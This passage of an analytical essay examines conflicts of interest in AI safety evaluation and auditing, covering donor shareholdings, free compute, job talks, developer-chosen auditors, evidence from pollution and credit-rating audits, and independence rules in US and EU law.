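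Redactions affect readers more than evaluators, who have already seen the evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the company's heavy redactions to METR's November assessment in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that helping other companies go faster would also increase the risks. That is a legitimate reason to redact. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A redaction becomes improper influence when a developer bargains with it, for example by agreeing to release a paragraph if the evaluator softens the summary.

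### Free computing

METR says developers have given it "significant free tokens", which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. The tokens it uses to test a developer's model are necessary for the evaluation, but the rest may be a gift.

Some research falls between these uses. An evaluator might develop a new test, try it on several models, and later use it in a formal evaluation of one of them. A practical way to classify the tokens is by whether the work needed that developer's model. Studying Claude's behaviour requires access to Claude, so tokens for that purpose are necessary even if the study isn't part of a formal evaluation. An evaluator who wants help writing code can use any good model and pay for it, so free tokens for that purpose are a gift.

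Evaluators could use separate accounts for testing a developer's models and for their other work. The developer would provide the first for free, and the evaluator would pay the normal price for the second. Suppose an evaluator with a budget of $20 million a year uses $5 million worth of free tokens, $4 million of it to test the donor's models. Paying for the other $1 million would take 5% of its budget and remove the gift. If it couldn't afford that, it could at least publish the amount for each use. Publishing only the $5 million total would make the gift look five times as large as it is, and mentioning free tokens without an amount would give readers no idea of its size.

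Paying for a coding assistant also lets an evaluator switch to another company's. If its engineers rely every day on one developer's free assistant, losing it would disrupt their work, even if the developer kept supplying models for testing.

Donors can cover these costs. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists a $600,000 grant from Coefficient Giving in July 2026 for the nonprofit's computing budget. Two months later, Coefficient Giving's connection with Anthropic's shareholders became part of a public argument.

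### Donors and the dispute over METR

On 14 September, two days after Amodei named METR as a suitable embedded evaluator, the writer Kevin Bass (2026) alleged that METR depended financially on Anthropic's success. He pointed to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who put Anthropic shares into the Good Ventures Foundation. Bass claimed that the shares had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months, that they made up most of the foundation's portfolio, and that the foundation's money supported METR's funders. He argued that METR had to avoid harming Anthropic because its funders would suffer. He concluded that the evaluator "is on Anthropic's payroll" and called for a congressional investigation.

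Some of this is well supported. Moskovitz confirmed that the Anthropic shares are in a foundation. According to Protos, Forbes estimated them at $500 million in November 2025 and later put the holding at up to 0.8% of Anthropic. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, so the most the holding could have been worth at that price is

0.8% × $965 billion ≈ $7.7 billion

This matches Bass's figure, so that figure is close to an upper limit and not a known value. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing doesn't name Anthropic, because it groups private investments together. Good Ventures is the founding partner of Coefficient Giving, though the two are legally separate.

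The link from these organisations to METR is much less clear. Protos did not verify Bass's claims. It found $3.7 million in grants from Coefficient Giving to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which Bass had also accused of serving Anthropic's interests, but it cites no grant to METR. Tarbell says donors don't control its reporting. METR's public list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, but the list is incomplete, and it includes pooled funds, through which a donor could fund METR without being named.

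Moskovitz replied that he and his wife get "no personal benefit" from the shares. Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. A commenter answered that the organisation's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Dario Amodei's sister Daniela. METR states in its conflict-of-interest policy that it has never received payment for assessments that identify a company and that it seeks broad and independent funding.

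None of these replies fully answers Bass. His argument doesn't require Moskovitz to get richer, because a foundation with more valuable shares can make larger grants, which benefit the recipients. But his conclusion goes well beyond his evidence. Being on a company's payroll means the company pays you, and nobody has shown that Anthropic pays METR. The evidence supports only a suspicion that some of METR's money may come, directly or through others, from people who would gain if Anthropic did well.

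#### How much a donor's shares matter

If Good Ventures held Anthropic shares worth $7.7 billion, it would lose $77 million from a METR report that cut Anthropic's value by 1%. That is more than the $71 million METR raised in six months. A donor in that position would have a strong financial interest in METR's findings.

METR's own interest would be much smaller. Suppose the foundation gave away 5% of its assets a year and 1% of that reached METR. (Both figures are invented.) The fall in the shares would then cost METR

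$77 million × 5% × 1% ≈ $39,000 a year

An organisation of METR's size would hardly notice. The danger is that an annoyed donor might stop giving, or that METR might worry about that. How likely this is depends on how much of METR's income comes from one donor and how that donor has treated other critical grantees, but Bass established neither.

In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier and that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. KSL notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Critical findings at such a sensitive time count against the idea that METR protects Anthropic's share price. But they are weaker evidence of METR's independence than they would be otherwise, because investors may welcome such rapid improvement. Bass also believes that alarming claims about AI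 help Anthropic.

#### METR's rule on donations

METR can't accept donations made "by or at the direction of" employees of the leading AI developers, according to its *Why donate?* page. The words "at the direction of" are useful because they stop an employee from donating through a fund. The rule is stricter than METR's earlier position. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to donations from some developers' employees, provided they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. She added that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

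However, the rule doesn't cover shareholders who work elsewhere. It stops a junior employee with $10,000 of shares from giving METR $100, but allows an investor with $10 million of the same shares, or an engineer who left the company last month, to give it $1 million.

Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 also lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He expects people to reply that billionaires have moved their shares into charities and that former employees have sold theirs, but he thinks this misses the point because the overall pattern of funding would remain. That pattern is a good reason for disclosure, but banning all donors who own shares would go too far. Most broad stock market funds hold Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia, so almost any large foundation will own shares in some of them.

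A better rule would require donors who provide a significant part of an evaluator's income, perhaps 5% or more, to state whether shares in any one developer make up more than, say, a tenth of their wealth or their foundation's assets. The evaluator would publish the answers and refuse money from a donor over that threshold if losing it would threaten the organisation. Pooled funds would have to provide the same information about their largest donors. Some donors would give less or go elsewhere, but METR's recent fundraising suggests that a well-known evaluator can afford to lose a few.

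Donors can also practise a version of industrial selection by mostly funding people who already share their view of which risks matter. Disclosing shareholdings wouldn't reveal this.

### Job offers

METR's November assessment is also the clearest known case of an AI evaluator with a possible job at the company under review. Citing METR's own disclosures, Bak-Coleman reports that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR correctly answered "No" to the AEF-1 checklist's question about simultaneous employment, since the evaluator was discussing a job but didn't yet have it.

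METR disclosed the job talks although the checklist did not require it to, but disclosure does not remove the evaluator's incentive. The SEC's rule, under which a person in job talks leaves the work at once, would suit METR too. Readers would also want to know how much the METR evaluator contributed, when the talks began, and whether a colleague checked the work.

It also matters who started the job talks. The evaluator has a conflict of interest either way, but if they applied for an advertised job, Anthropic may have done nothing wrong. If a manager who knew about the assessment approached them, an informed outsider would have much more reason to suspect an attempt to influence the assessment. A developer can avoid this suspicion by giving its recruiters a list of people currently assessing it and telling the recruiters not to approach them until the assessment is over.

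The assessment's critical conclusions don't show whether the talks had any effect. Better evidence comes from credit rating agencies, whose analysts sometimes go to work for companies they have rated. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. It found that the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, but found no similar inflation in their ratings of other companies.

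This makes it unlikely that the analysts were just generally lenient. An innocent explanation is still possible, since an analyst who sincerely admires a company may both rate it highly and want to work there. Even then, the rating would mislead investors, and a rule against judging a prospective employer would help. AI evaluators may face a stronger temptation than credit analysts because developers pay much more.

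Koivula and Tlaie list later jobs at a company among the risks to assessors' independence, alongside shares and reliance on regular contracts from one client. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests cooling-off periods in evaluators' contracts, but mainly to protect the developer's secrets. Such a period might stop an evaluator from joining a rival but still let her join the developer she had just assessed. To protect her independence, it would have to stop her from joining that developer.

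A long ban could make evaluators harder to recruit. Barnes wrote that METR already found it hard to recruit because of what AI companies pay, and a researcher might refuse a job that kept her out of the best-paid part of the field for two years. A narrower rule would ban job talks from the start of an assessment until three months after publication, and make evaluators report any approach they receive in that time. An evaluator who wanted to leave sooner could hand over the assessment before starting talks. This rule wouldn't stop evaluators from hoping for a job next year, but that hope wouldn't be tied to a particular offer.

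People also move from developers to evaluators and between evaluators and their donors. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Page Hedley, who was a policy adviser at OpenAI and then ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. Hedley now heads Guidelight, an AI standards organisation. Such a career gives someone useful knowledge of all three kinds of organisation, and is by itself weak evidence of leniency towards any of them. A conflict of interest arises when they have to judge their own past work, still hold shares in a former employer, or expect to return to one.

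### Work that a developer commissions

A developer may also pay an evaluator to build a test that others will use to judge the developer's models. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems built by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group. Epoch AI introduced the test in November 2024 but did not disclose the funding until after OpenAI announced in December that its o3 model had solved about a quarter of the problems. Earlier models had solved around 2%.

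In January 2025 it became widely known that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems said they had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI acknowledged that the organisation should have been more open. He said its contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around the time o3 was announced, and that he regretted not negotiating harder for the right to tell contributors sooner. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch AI was withholding a separate set of problems from OpenAI so that it could check the results.

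Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems or asked Epoch AI to make them easier. It is also reasonable for a developer to pay for a good test, since somebody has to pay the mathematicians. Keeping the funding secret was harder to defend, because contributors couldn't decide whether to work on a project for OpenAI, and readers of the first results couldn't take the funding into account.

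Access to the solutions created a separate problem, because a model that has seen the answers can get a misleading score even if everyone at the evaluator is impartial. Rules on payments and gifts would not prevent this. The problems Epoch AI held back were a better safeguard because they could reveal an inflated score without anyone having to trust a verbal promise.

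## Auditors chosen and paid by the company they audit

Each of the six companies that signed September's White House accord will choose its own safety auditor, pay it, and decide whether to hire it again. Public companies hire their financial auditors on similar terms, and hardly anyone regards the fee as improper. A flat fee at a normal price pays for the work and does not reward any particular finding. But a company that can replace its auditor can make even a flat fee depend on the findings without saying so in the contract.

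### How a flat fee becomes a reward

A developer's influence over its auditor can begin when it chooses one. It can read what the candidates have published and ask other companies what they were like to work with. Even if it sincerely wants a good audit, it may prefer a firm that seems pragmatic to one that found many faults last year. Auditors know this, so they have a reason to seem accommodating before they sign a contract.

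Once it has the contract, the auditor starts to think about next year. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, loosely estimate that a safety audit lasting several months might cost $1 million or more. Suppose an auditor charges $1 million a year and keeps $200,000 of it as profit. After a favourable report it has a 90% chance of keeping the client for another year, and after a critical one it has a 50% chance. If it keeps the client and its later reports are favourable, the relationship will last another ten years on average and bring in $2 million of profit. The critical report therefore costs the auditor

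(0.90 − 0.50) × $200,000 ÷ (1 − 0.90) = $800,000

That is four times the profit on this year's audit. (The figures are invented, and they ignore that money is worth less if it comes later.) An auditor who believes that a critical report would make renewal less likely is under pressure even if the developer has no intention of punishing anyone.

An auditor that also sells other services to the developer has more to lose from a critical report. If it earns another $1 million a year in profit from consulting, and would lose that work along with the audit, the critical report costs it $4.8 million. The consultants may never speak to the audit team, but the firm's leaders see both accounts and decide who gets promoted.

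A developer can also shop around for a lenient opinion. Suppose its safety controls are inadequate, and any one auditor has a 20% chance of wrongly approving them. If the developer sounds out up to three auditors and hires the first that leans towards approval, the chance of a wrong approval rises to

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

With five auditors it is 67%, assuming they make their mistakes independently. None of them has to be dishonest. The public sees one favourable report by a respectable firm and never hears about the conversations with the others.

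Weil (2026), a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that competition among private auditors will lower standards, although supporters of private auditing expect it to raise them. Weil accepts that auditors also fear for their reputations and licences, but expects developers' preference for lenient auditors to outweigh those fears. This prediction is plausible but untested in AI. A developer that needs to convince a sceptical government or a large customer might pay extra for a strict auditor, at least if the customer can tell which auditors are strict.

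A flat, reasonable fee is still not improper influence by itself. The prospect of renewal is harder to defend when the developer alone decides whether to renew, because that prospect is likely to affect the auditor's judgment and has nothing to do with the evidence.

### What happened when somebody else chose, or began to pay

The best evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India that required certain polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which the researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. The other half continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

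Plants in the new system could no longer choose their auditors. The experimenters assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements (back-checking). In the second year of the two-year experiment, they also tied part of the auditors' pay to accuracy.

Under the old system, many auditors reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. They reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, while independent measurements found that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants they audited also cut their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they could no longer rely on a false report.

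Every plant in the new system had random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show what any of them would have achieved alone. The effect also appeared when the researchers compared the same auditors' work under both systems, which suggests that the new rules changed how auditors behaved rather than only attracting more honest ones. But auditors might have become honest because plants could no longer fire them, because someone might repeat their tests the following week, or because the central fee covered the cost of doing the job properly.

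Back-checks would be the hardest part to copy in AI audits. A second technician can take a reading from the same chimney, but a second auditor who asks whether a developer's monitoring is adequate has to make a judgment, and may disagree with the first for good reasons. Regulators could start by back-checking the parts of an AI audit that are closer to measurement, such as whether a log exists or whether a safeguard blocks a stated share of attacks.

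Credit ratings offer a different kind of evidence, because one agency changed who paid while another did not. In the early 1970s Moody's charged the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until it switched to charging the companies in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's before the switch, but afterwards its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

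Standard & Poor's ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, either because the agency could expect larger fees or because the borrower was weaker. The agency might have been too harsh when investors paid, but a general correction would probably not have followed that pattern. The study covers only one change at one agency half a century ago. Bond investors also had other information about the companies, usually much more than readers of an AI audit have about the developer.

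Both studies are more useful than the experiment in which auditors only imagined who had hired them, because these auditors were paid by real clients. Neither gives a number that can be applied to AI, but together they make it reasonable to expect some leniency from an auditor the developer chooses and pays, and to ask the developer to justify the arrangement.

### What the laws say about independence

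Lawmakers have started to require AI audits, and most of their rules include an independence clause. These clauses deal mainly with what the auditor owns and how the company calculates the auditor's pay. They contain little about who picks the auditor.

#### Illinois

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside safety audits of the largest AI developers. California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties but did not require such audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 1 January 2028, frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an auditor every year.

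The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) forbids a developer to hire an auditor if either "has a financial interest in the other party". The developer may pay the auditor but may not "condition any payment or the amount of any payment on the results".

The Act never defines "financial interest". A firm with a large consulting contract could still audit the developer if the term means ownership, but not if it includes any continuing business. Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic, might qualify to audit Anthropic on the first reading and would fail on the second. The Act also leaves unclear whether an employee's shares count as the audit firm's interest. It requires the audit report to disclose any conflicts of interest among the staff who worked on it, which suggests legislators expected some conflicted people to take part.

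The ban covers only the developer and its own auditor. If Anthropic still owns part of Goodfire, that stake would bar Goodfire from auditing Anthropic but not from auditing OpenAI.

The audit clause doesn't limit the developer's freedom to change auditors. The developer must publish a redacted copy of an audit report within 30 days of receiving it, which makes an unfavorable report harder to hide. But a developer that dislikes the auditor's findings partway through could end the contract before there is a report to publish. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A first violation could therefore cost the developer about as much as one thorough audit.

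#### California

California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. SB 813 creates the status of independent verification organisation, and AB 1405 regulates anyone who sells audits of compliance with the state's AI laws.

According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a verification organisation may accept payment "at reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, but not payment that depends on the results. It should also have "no operational or management dependence" on that company. A state agency must turn these and other criteria into a working system by 1 January 2028, after consulting groups that must include engineers from competing AI companies.

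The clause on pay sets a fixed limit, but another clause requires the organisation to ensure that financial relationships "do not impact the judgment and decisionmaking of the IVO". Read literally, this is a test of actual influence. Nobody could show compliance with it, for the same reason that critics can seldom show that a benefit changed a report. The agency would do better to ask whether the relationship creates a serious risk of influence.

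"Operational dependence" also needs a definition. If the term included access to models, it would disqualify every auditor, so it should cover only things the auditor could get elsewhere, such as an office or a coding assistant. "Reasonable market rates" will be hard to apply while the market is small and some evaluators charge nothing.

Companies don't have to hire a verification organisation. An earlier version of the bill would have protected those that met its standards from some lawsuits, and Weil objected that this would encourage developers to do only what earned them protection. The enacted version removes that protection and makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A favourable audit can still help a developer in court, so developers still have some incentive to find a friendly auditor, though a weaker one.

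AB 1405 comes closest to the informed-outsider test. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must decline an audit if they have an interest or relationship that "would reasonably be expected to impair" their independence or objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't by itself count as such an interest. The law doesn't specify whose expectation matters (an investor's, an auditor's or a worried resident's) or what makes pay reasonable. It also doesn't expressly ban pay that depends on the result, though such a deal would surely fail the general test.

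The law adds some fixed limits. Auditors may not assess their own work, and an individual may not negotiate for a job with the company while taking part in its audit. Anyone who had material responsibility at the company for the subject of an audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit. The enacted version dropped that rule, so an auditor could start negotiating for a job with the company soon after signing the report.

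Licensed accountants who follow their profession's rules automatically satisfy the independence clause. This avoids duplicate rules, but accountants wrote their profession's rules for other kinds of audit. In these audits, a tie to the engineers who built a safeguard matters more than a tie to the finance department. The registration requirement and its ban on unregistered auditors begin on 1 January 2029.

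#### Europe and New York City

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (2022) requires very large online platforms and search engines to undergo independent audits at their own expense at least once a year. Auditors must have no conflicts of interest with the platform. They must not have sold it other services "related to the matters audited" in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so in the 12 months after it. They may not audit it for more than ten consecutive years or charge fees that are "contingent on the result of the audit".

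This clause covers the sale of other services more completely than the others do. But the article leaves open which services count as "related" to an audit of, say, a platform's handling of illegal content. Advice on content moderation plainly counts, but a contract ten times as large to install the platform's payroll software probably doesn't, although losing it would hurt the auditor more. The ten-year limit deals with auditors who get too comfortable, but for the first nine years an auditor can still hope to be renewed.

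Under New York City's rules for Local Law 144, an independent auditor must check software for bias before employers use it to help choose whom to hire or promote. The auditor must be "capable of exercising objective and impartial judgment", which resembles the SEC's standard for financial auditors. The SEC's standard depends on whether a reasonable investor would consider the auditor capable of this. The city's rules omit that test, so it isn't clear who should decide. The rules also disqualify anyone who helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, who works for the employer or vendor during the audit, or who has a direct or "material indirect" financial interest in either. They don't specify when an indirect interest becomes material.

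The five texts differ considerably in the ties they name:

| Law | Pay that depends on the result | Shares in the company | Other paid work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Banned | Banned as a "financial interest", at least for the audit firm itself | Not mentioned |
| California SB 813 | Banned | Left to the state agency | Left to the state agency |
| California AB 1405 | Not mentioned | Banned if likely to impair independence | Banned if likely to impair independence, or if the auditor would assess its own work |
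| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Banned | Covered by a general ban on conflicts | Banned for a year before and after, if related to the audit |
| New York City hiring-tool rules | Not mentioned | Direct and material indirect interests banned | Banned if it involved using, developing or distributing the tool |

None of them takes the choice of auditor away from the companies concerned, or requires a company to explain why it replaced one.

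Brundage and colleagues explain that companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must get independent external evaluations of their models if they can find qualified assessors. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. The exception for companies that can't find qualified assessors is the weak point, because the company carries out the search itself and may prefer not to find any.

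In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to undergo assessments every six months. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the Department of Commerce would license the assessors. Developers would still hire them, according to Weil. Licensing can keep out incompetent firms and punish blatant favouritism, but a developer could still seek out the most lenient licensed firm.

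The accord's auditors will start work before most of these rules apply to them. The deadline for hiring them is a year before Illinois's independence clause takes effect and two years before California's registration requirement does.

### AVERI's rule on auditors' shares

Brundage and colleagues propose a compromise for experts who still own shares in an AI developer. The lead auditor should hold no direct equity in the company under audit and should disclose any indirect holdings. Everyone else on the audit may hold equity but must disclose it. Brundage, the lead author, heads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing.

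Direct equity means shares, and indirect equity could be a stake held through a stock market fund. Suppose a lead auditor has $500,000 in a fund that keeps 5% of its money in the developer's parent company. If a harsh report cut the parent's value by 2%, the auditor would lose $500. A colleague with $2 million of the developer's own shares would lose $40,000 if they also fell by 2%. Whether equity is direct or indirect is therefore a fair guide to how much an auditor could lose, but the size of the stake matters more. Someone with a very large fund holding could have more to lose than someone with ten shares.

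The lead is treated differently because excluding everyone who can't yet sell their shares could leave too few qualified people. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task, so the audit could still use their expertise while someone else takes responsibility for the conclusions.

A weakness of the proposal is that a subcontractor may do the work that decides the audit. If the only team member who understands how attackers steal a model owns $2 million of the company's shares, the lead can't really check that person's work. The proposal acknowledges that a lead could act as a front for a subcontractor, and it suggests requiring leads to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. Signing makes leads more careful but doesn't give them the expertise they lack. If a finding could change the overall conclusion,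 someone without shares should repeat the test or at least review the raw results.

The proposal also makes no special provision for a spouse's shares. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a stricter rule, which would bar people from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family hold direct equity in it. That rule is better when someone else can do the evaluation. AVERI's is a reasonable exception when nobody else can, but the audit report should then explain why. Several contributors to the AVERI paper work for organisations that assess AI companies and would benefit from a flexible rule, but the shortage of evaluators they describe is real.

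The same paper recognises that specialist auditors may struggle to stay under a 15% cap on the share of income from one client. It suggests that firms could diversify by working for other AI companies or doing other kinds of work. Other kinds of work would help only if they came from other clients, since a consulting contract with the same developer would make the auditor more dependent on it.

### Taking the choice away from the company

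Brundage and colleagues prefer that auditors not depend financially on the companies they audit. In January 2026 they called for progress towards this by the end of the year, but the accord moved away from it. Their proposal grades audits by how much confidence they provide. Only the upper levels, which they don't consider feasible yet, require someone other than the company to pay the auditor. They list several alternatives but recommend none, because there is little evidence about how well any of them works.

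#### A pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues want a law that makes companies pay into a common fund. One body would decide which auditors are qualified, and a separately governed administrator would assign and pay them. Auditors would bid by submitting an evaluation plan. The administrator would compare prices only among bidders with adequate skills and security, and could rotate the work among them. A company could object to an auditor because of a documented conflict or a lack of qualifications, but couldn't pick one it preferred. The administrator would pay auditors for completing agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

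Funding should not be a serious obstacle. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that the Illinois law covers, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue. Existing schemes show that compulsory fees can work. Public companies pay fees that support the American audit regulator, and drug companies pay for the Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products.

Critics have long complained that the drug fees make the agency too attentive to the industry's wish for quick decisions, even though no company chooses its own reviewer. A fund for AI audits could face similar pressure, because most of its money would come from a handful of very rich companies that could lobby together to keep it small. The fund would also replace many buyers of audits with one. Auditors who no longer worried about pleasing a developer might start to worry about pleasing the fund's administrator,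 who could prefer cheap or politically convenient audits. Kalkar and colleagues propose independent checks on the fund's budget and accounts. They also suggest that it may be wise to protect the body that approves auditors from political shifts, though none of these institutions exists yet.

Paying auditors from a pooled fund does little if the developer still chooses the auditor. In the earlier calculation, a critical report cost the auditor $800,000 by making renewal less likely, and the loss would be the same if a fund paid the fee. Some proposals for pooled funding of AI evaluators focus on who pays and are vague about who chooses the evaluator.

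#### Assignment by a public body

A regulator can also choose the auditor and bill the company directly, without using a fund. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a financial firm to undergo a review by an outside expert, known as a "skilled person". Either the authority or the firm appoints the reviewer, but the firm always pays. When the authority appoints the reviewer, the reviewer has no reason to try to please the firm.

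Weil objects that a public body able to supervise private auditors well would need the technical expertise and independence that governments are assumed to lack. A government with such a body would have much less reason to use private auditors. This objection is strong against a regulator that rechecks every audit, but weaker against one that only assigns auditors at random from an approved list. Random assignment takes no expertise, and deciding who belongs on the list takes some, but far less than auditing a frontier model.

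Random assignment works best when the auditors are interchangeable. Gujarat's auditors all measured the same kinds of pollution, but if only two of five approved AI auditors understand biological weapons, a lottery among all five could select one who isn't competent to do the audit. The regulator would have to choose between those two, and each developer would soon know them well. Developers also worry that auditors who move between rivals will carry secrets with them. Confidentiality duties can reduce that risk, and financial auditors already manage the same risk, but a developer has a legitimate interest in who sees its unreleased work and should be able to object for a stated reason.

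#### Insurers that bear the loss

Weil would replace the auditor with an insurer. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, and insurers would assess them, or hire independent firms to do it, before setting a price. An insurer that was too lenient would have to pay the resulting claims, but being too strict would lose it the client. The government would only have to set minimum cover and check that insurers could pay.

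Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products, began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who needed to know whether electrical equipment would burn down the buildings they insured. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks this arrangement still works because buyers want appliances that won't hurt them, whereas an AI model can harm people who never chose to use it.

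The main weakness, which Weil acknowledges, is that no insurer can pay for the worst disasters. Suppose a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and its policy covers up to $1 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $1 million. An audit that cost $2 million and halved the risk would prevent $50 million of expected harm but save the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer would have no financial reason to commission it. If the risk were instead a 5% chance of $200 million in harm, halving it would save the insurer $5 million, which is more than the audit would cost.

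Insurance therefore suits ordinary harms better than the catastrophes that most frontier AI audits concern. Weil replies that many precautions, such as containing models properly during tests, reduce both kinds of risk. That is often true, but some dangers have no smaller version that would lead to insurance claims. For extreme risks, Weil would add public oversight, make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

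Another difficulty is that insurers pay only when someone can hold the developer liable, so harm that the courts don't recognise would not affect premiums. Insurers also have little record of past losses to guide them. Weil points out that insurers covered satellites before any had a history of failure, and could charge developers more when their models are hard to assess. Charging more for uncertainty would give developers a reason to be open with auditors, but the amount might reflect little more than the insurer's guess.

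#### What a developer could do now

The best candidate for a trial is to assign auditors from an approved list, set their fees by rule and check their work at random. This is closest to the package that worked in Gujarat, but it needs a regulator with legal powers. Until one exists, a developer that wanted its audit to be credible could give up some control by contract. It could hire an auditor for a single three-year term with no renewal, agree to buy nothing else from that firm, and promise to dismiss it only for reasons the auditor is free to publish. The developer could also disclose which other firms it approached first.

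Under such a contract the auditor would have no renewal to lose, so a critical report would no longer cost it $800,000. Other developers would still read the report when they chose their own auditors, so a strict firm might lose work elsewhere. No developer can prevent this on its own.

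## Members of safety boards and oversight trusts

A developer can keep an auditor at some distance by hiring it for one fixed term and buying nothing else from it. It can't do that with its own directors, who usually draw their pay from the company, stay for years and owe it a legal duty of loyalty. Many companies also expect directors to own shares. Directors are supposed to advance the developer's interests, whereas an evaluator who tried to do so would be doing the job badly. Payment alone can't be the test of improper influence, because then no company could have a paid director. A better test is whom a director might favour, and in which decisions.

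### How company law judges independence

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations. Delaware's courts consider whether a director has a material personal interest in a decision, or is "beholden" to someone who does. A challenger doesn't have to prove that the interest or relationship changed the director's vote. Judges look at how much the benefit matters to that director, so a $100,000 consulting contract might compromise a retired academic but not a billionaire.

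*In re Oracle* (2003) shows that concerns about independence can extend well beyond money. Shareholders had accused Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, and three other directors of insider trading. Oracle asked two newer directors, both Stanford professors, to decide whether the company should pursue the claims, and they recommended dropping them. One of the accused directors also taught at Stanford and had once taught one of the two professors. Another accused director chaired a foundation that had given the university $11.7 million. Ellison had also donated millions to Stanford and was publicly considering donating more.

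The professors had tenure, and their pay didn't depend on these gifts. The judge, Leo Strine, still refused to treat them as independent. He reasoned that people care about more than money, and that it is hard to accuse a colleague or a major donor to one's university of serious wrongdoing. He did not find that the professors had acted in bad faith.

The burden of proof mattered because the two professors had to show that they were independent, whereas Delaware courts presume that directors are independent in most shareholder lawsuits. In a 2004 case about Martha Stewart's company, the Delaware Supreme Court held that ordinary friendship and moving in the same social circles were not enough to rebut that presumption.

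In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), gratitude was enough to put a director's independence in doubt. The case followed a listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell that killed three people. The court had to decide whether the director, a former finance chief, could impartially consider a lawsuit against the chief executive, Paul Kruse. The director owed his long career at the company to Kruse's family, which had also led a campaign to raise $450,000 for a college building named after the director. He had once voted against Kruse on whether the same person should be chief executive and chairman, but the court held that this vote didn't remove the doubt about his independence, at least at that early stage of the case.

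The court also let the shareholder pursue a claim that Blue Bell's board had made no effort to monitor food safety. An AI developer's directors could face a similar claim if they never arranged to hear about the safety of its models.

#### The 2025 change in Delaware

In 2025 Delaware's legislature made it harder to challenge directors' independence in cases about conflicted transactions. Under the amended section 144 of its corporation law, if the board of a listed company determines that a director meets the stock exchange's independence criteria, courts must presume that the director is disinterested in any transaction to which he or she is not a party. A challenger can overcome the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts".

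The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the Section 144 amendments in *Rutledge v. Clearway* on 27 February 2026, including their application to most past transactions, according to Sidley (*Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Section 144 Safe Harbor Amendments*, 2026). Directors and controlling shareholders are safe from damages if they meet the law's conditions, which can include approval by an informed committee of disinterested directors (Skadden, 2026). Saul Ewing expects courts to dismiss more of these cases early (*Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Delaware General Corporation Law Section 144 Amendments*).

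Section 144 has more bearing on a developer's contracts than on its model releases, because releasing a model is not usually a transaction with an insider. The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's $20 billion deal with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Sam Altman and another OpenAI director, Adam D'Angelo, personally held equity. OpenAI can't use the new presumption while its shares are unlisted, but Anthropic could once its shares are trading.

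#### What the stock exchanges count

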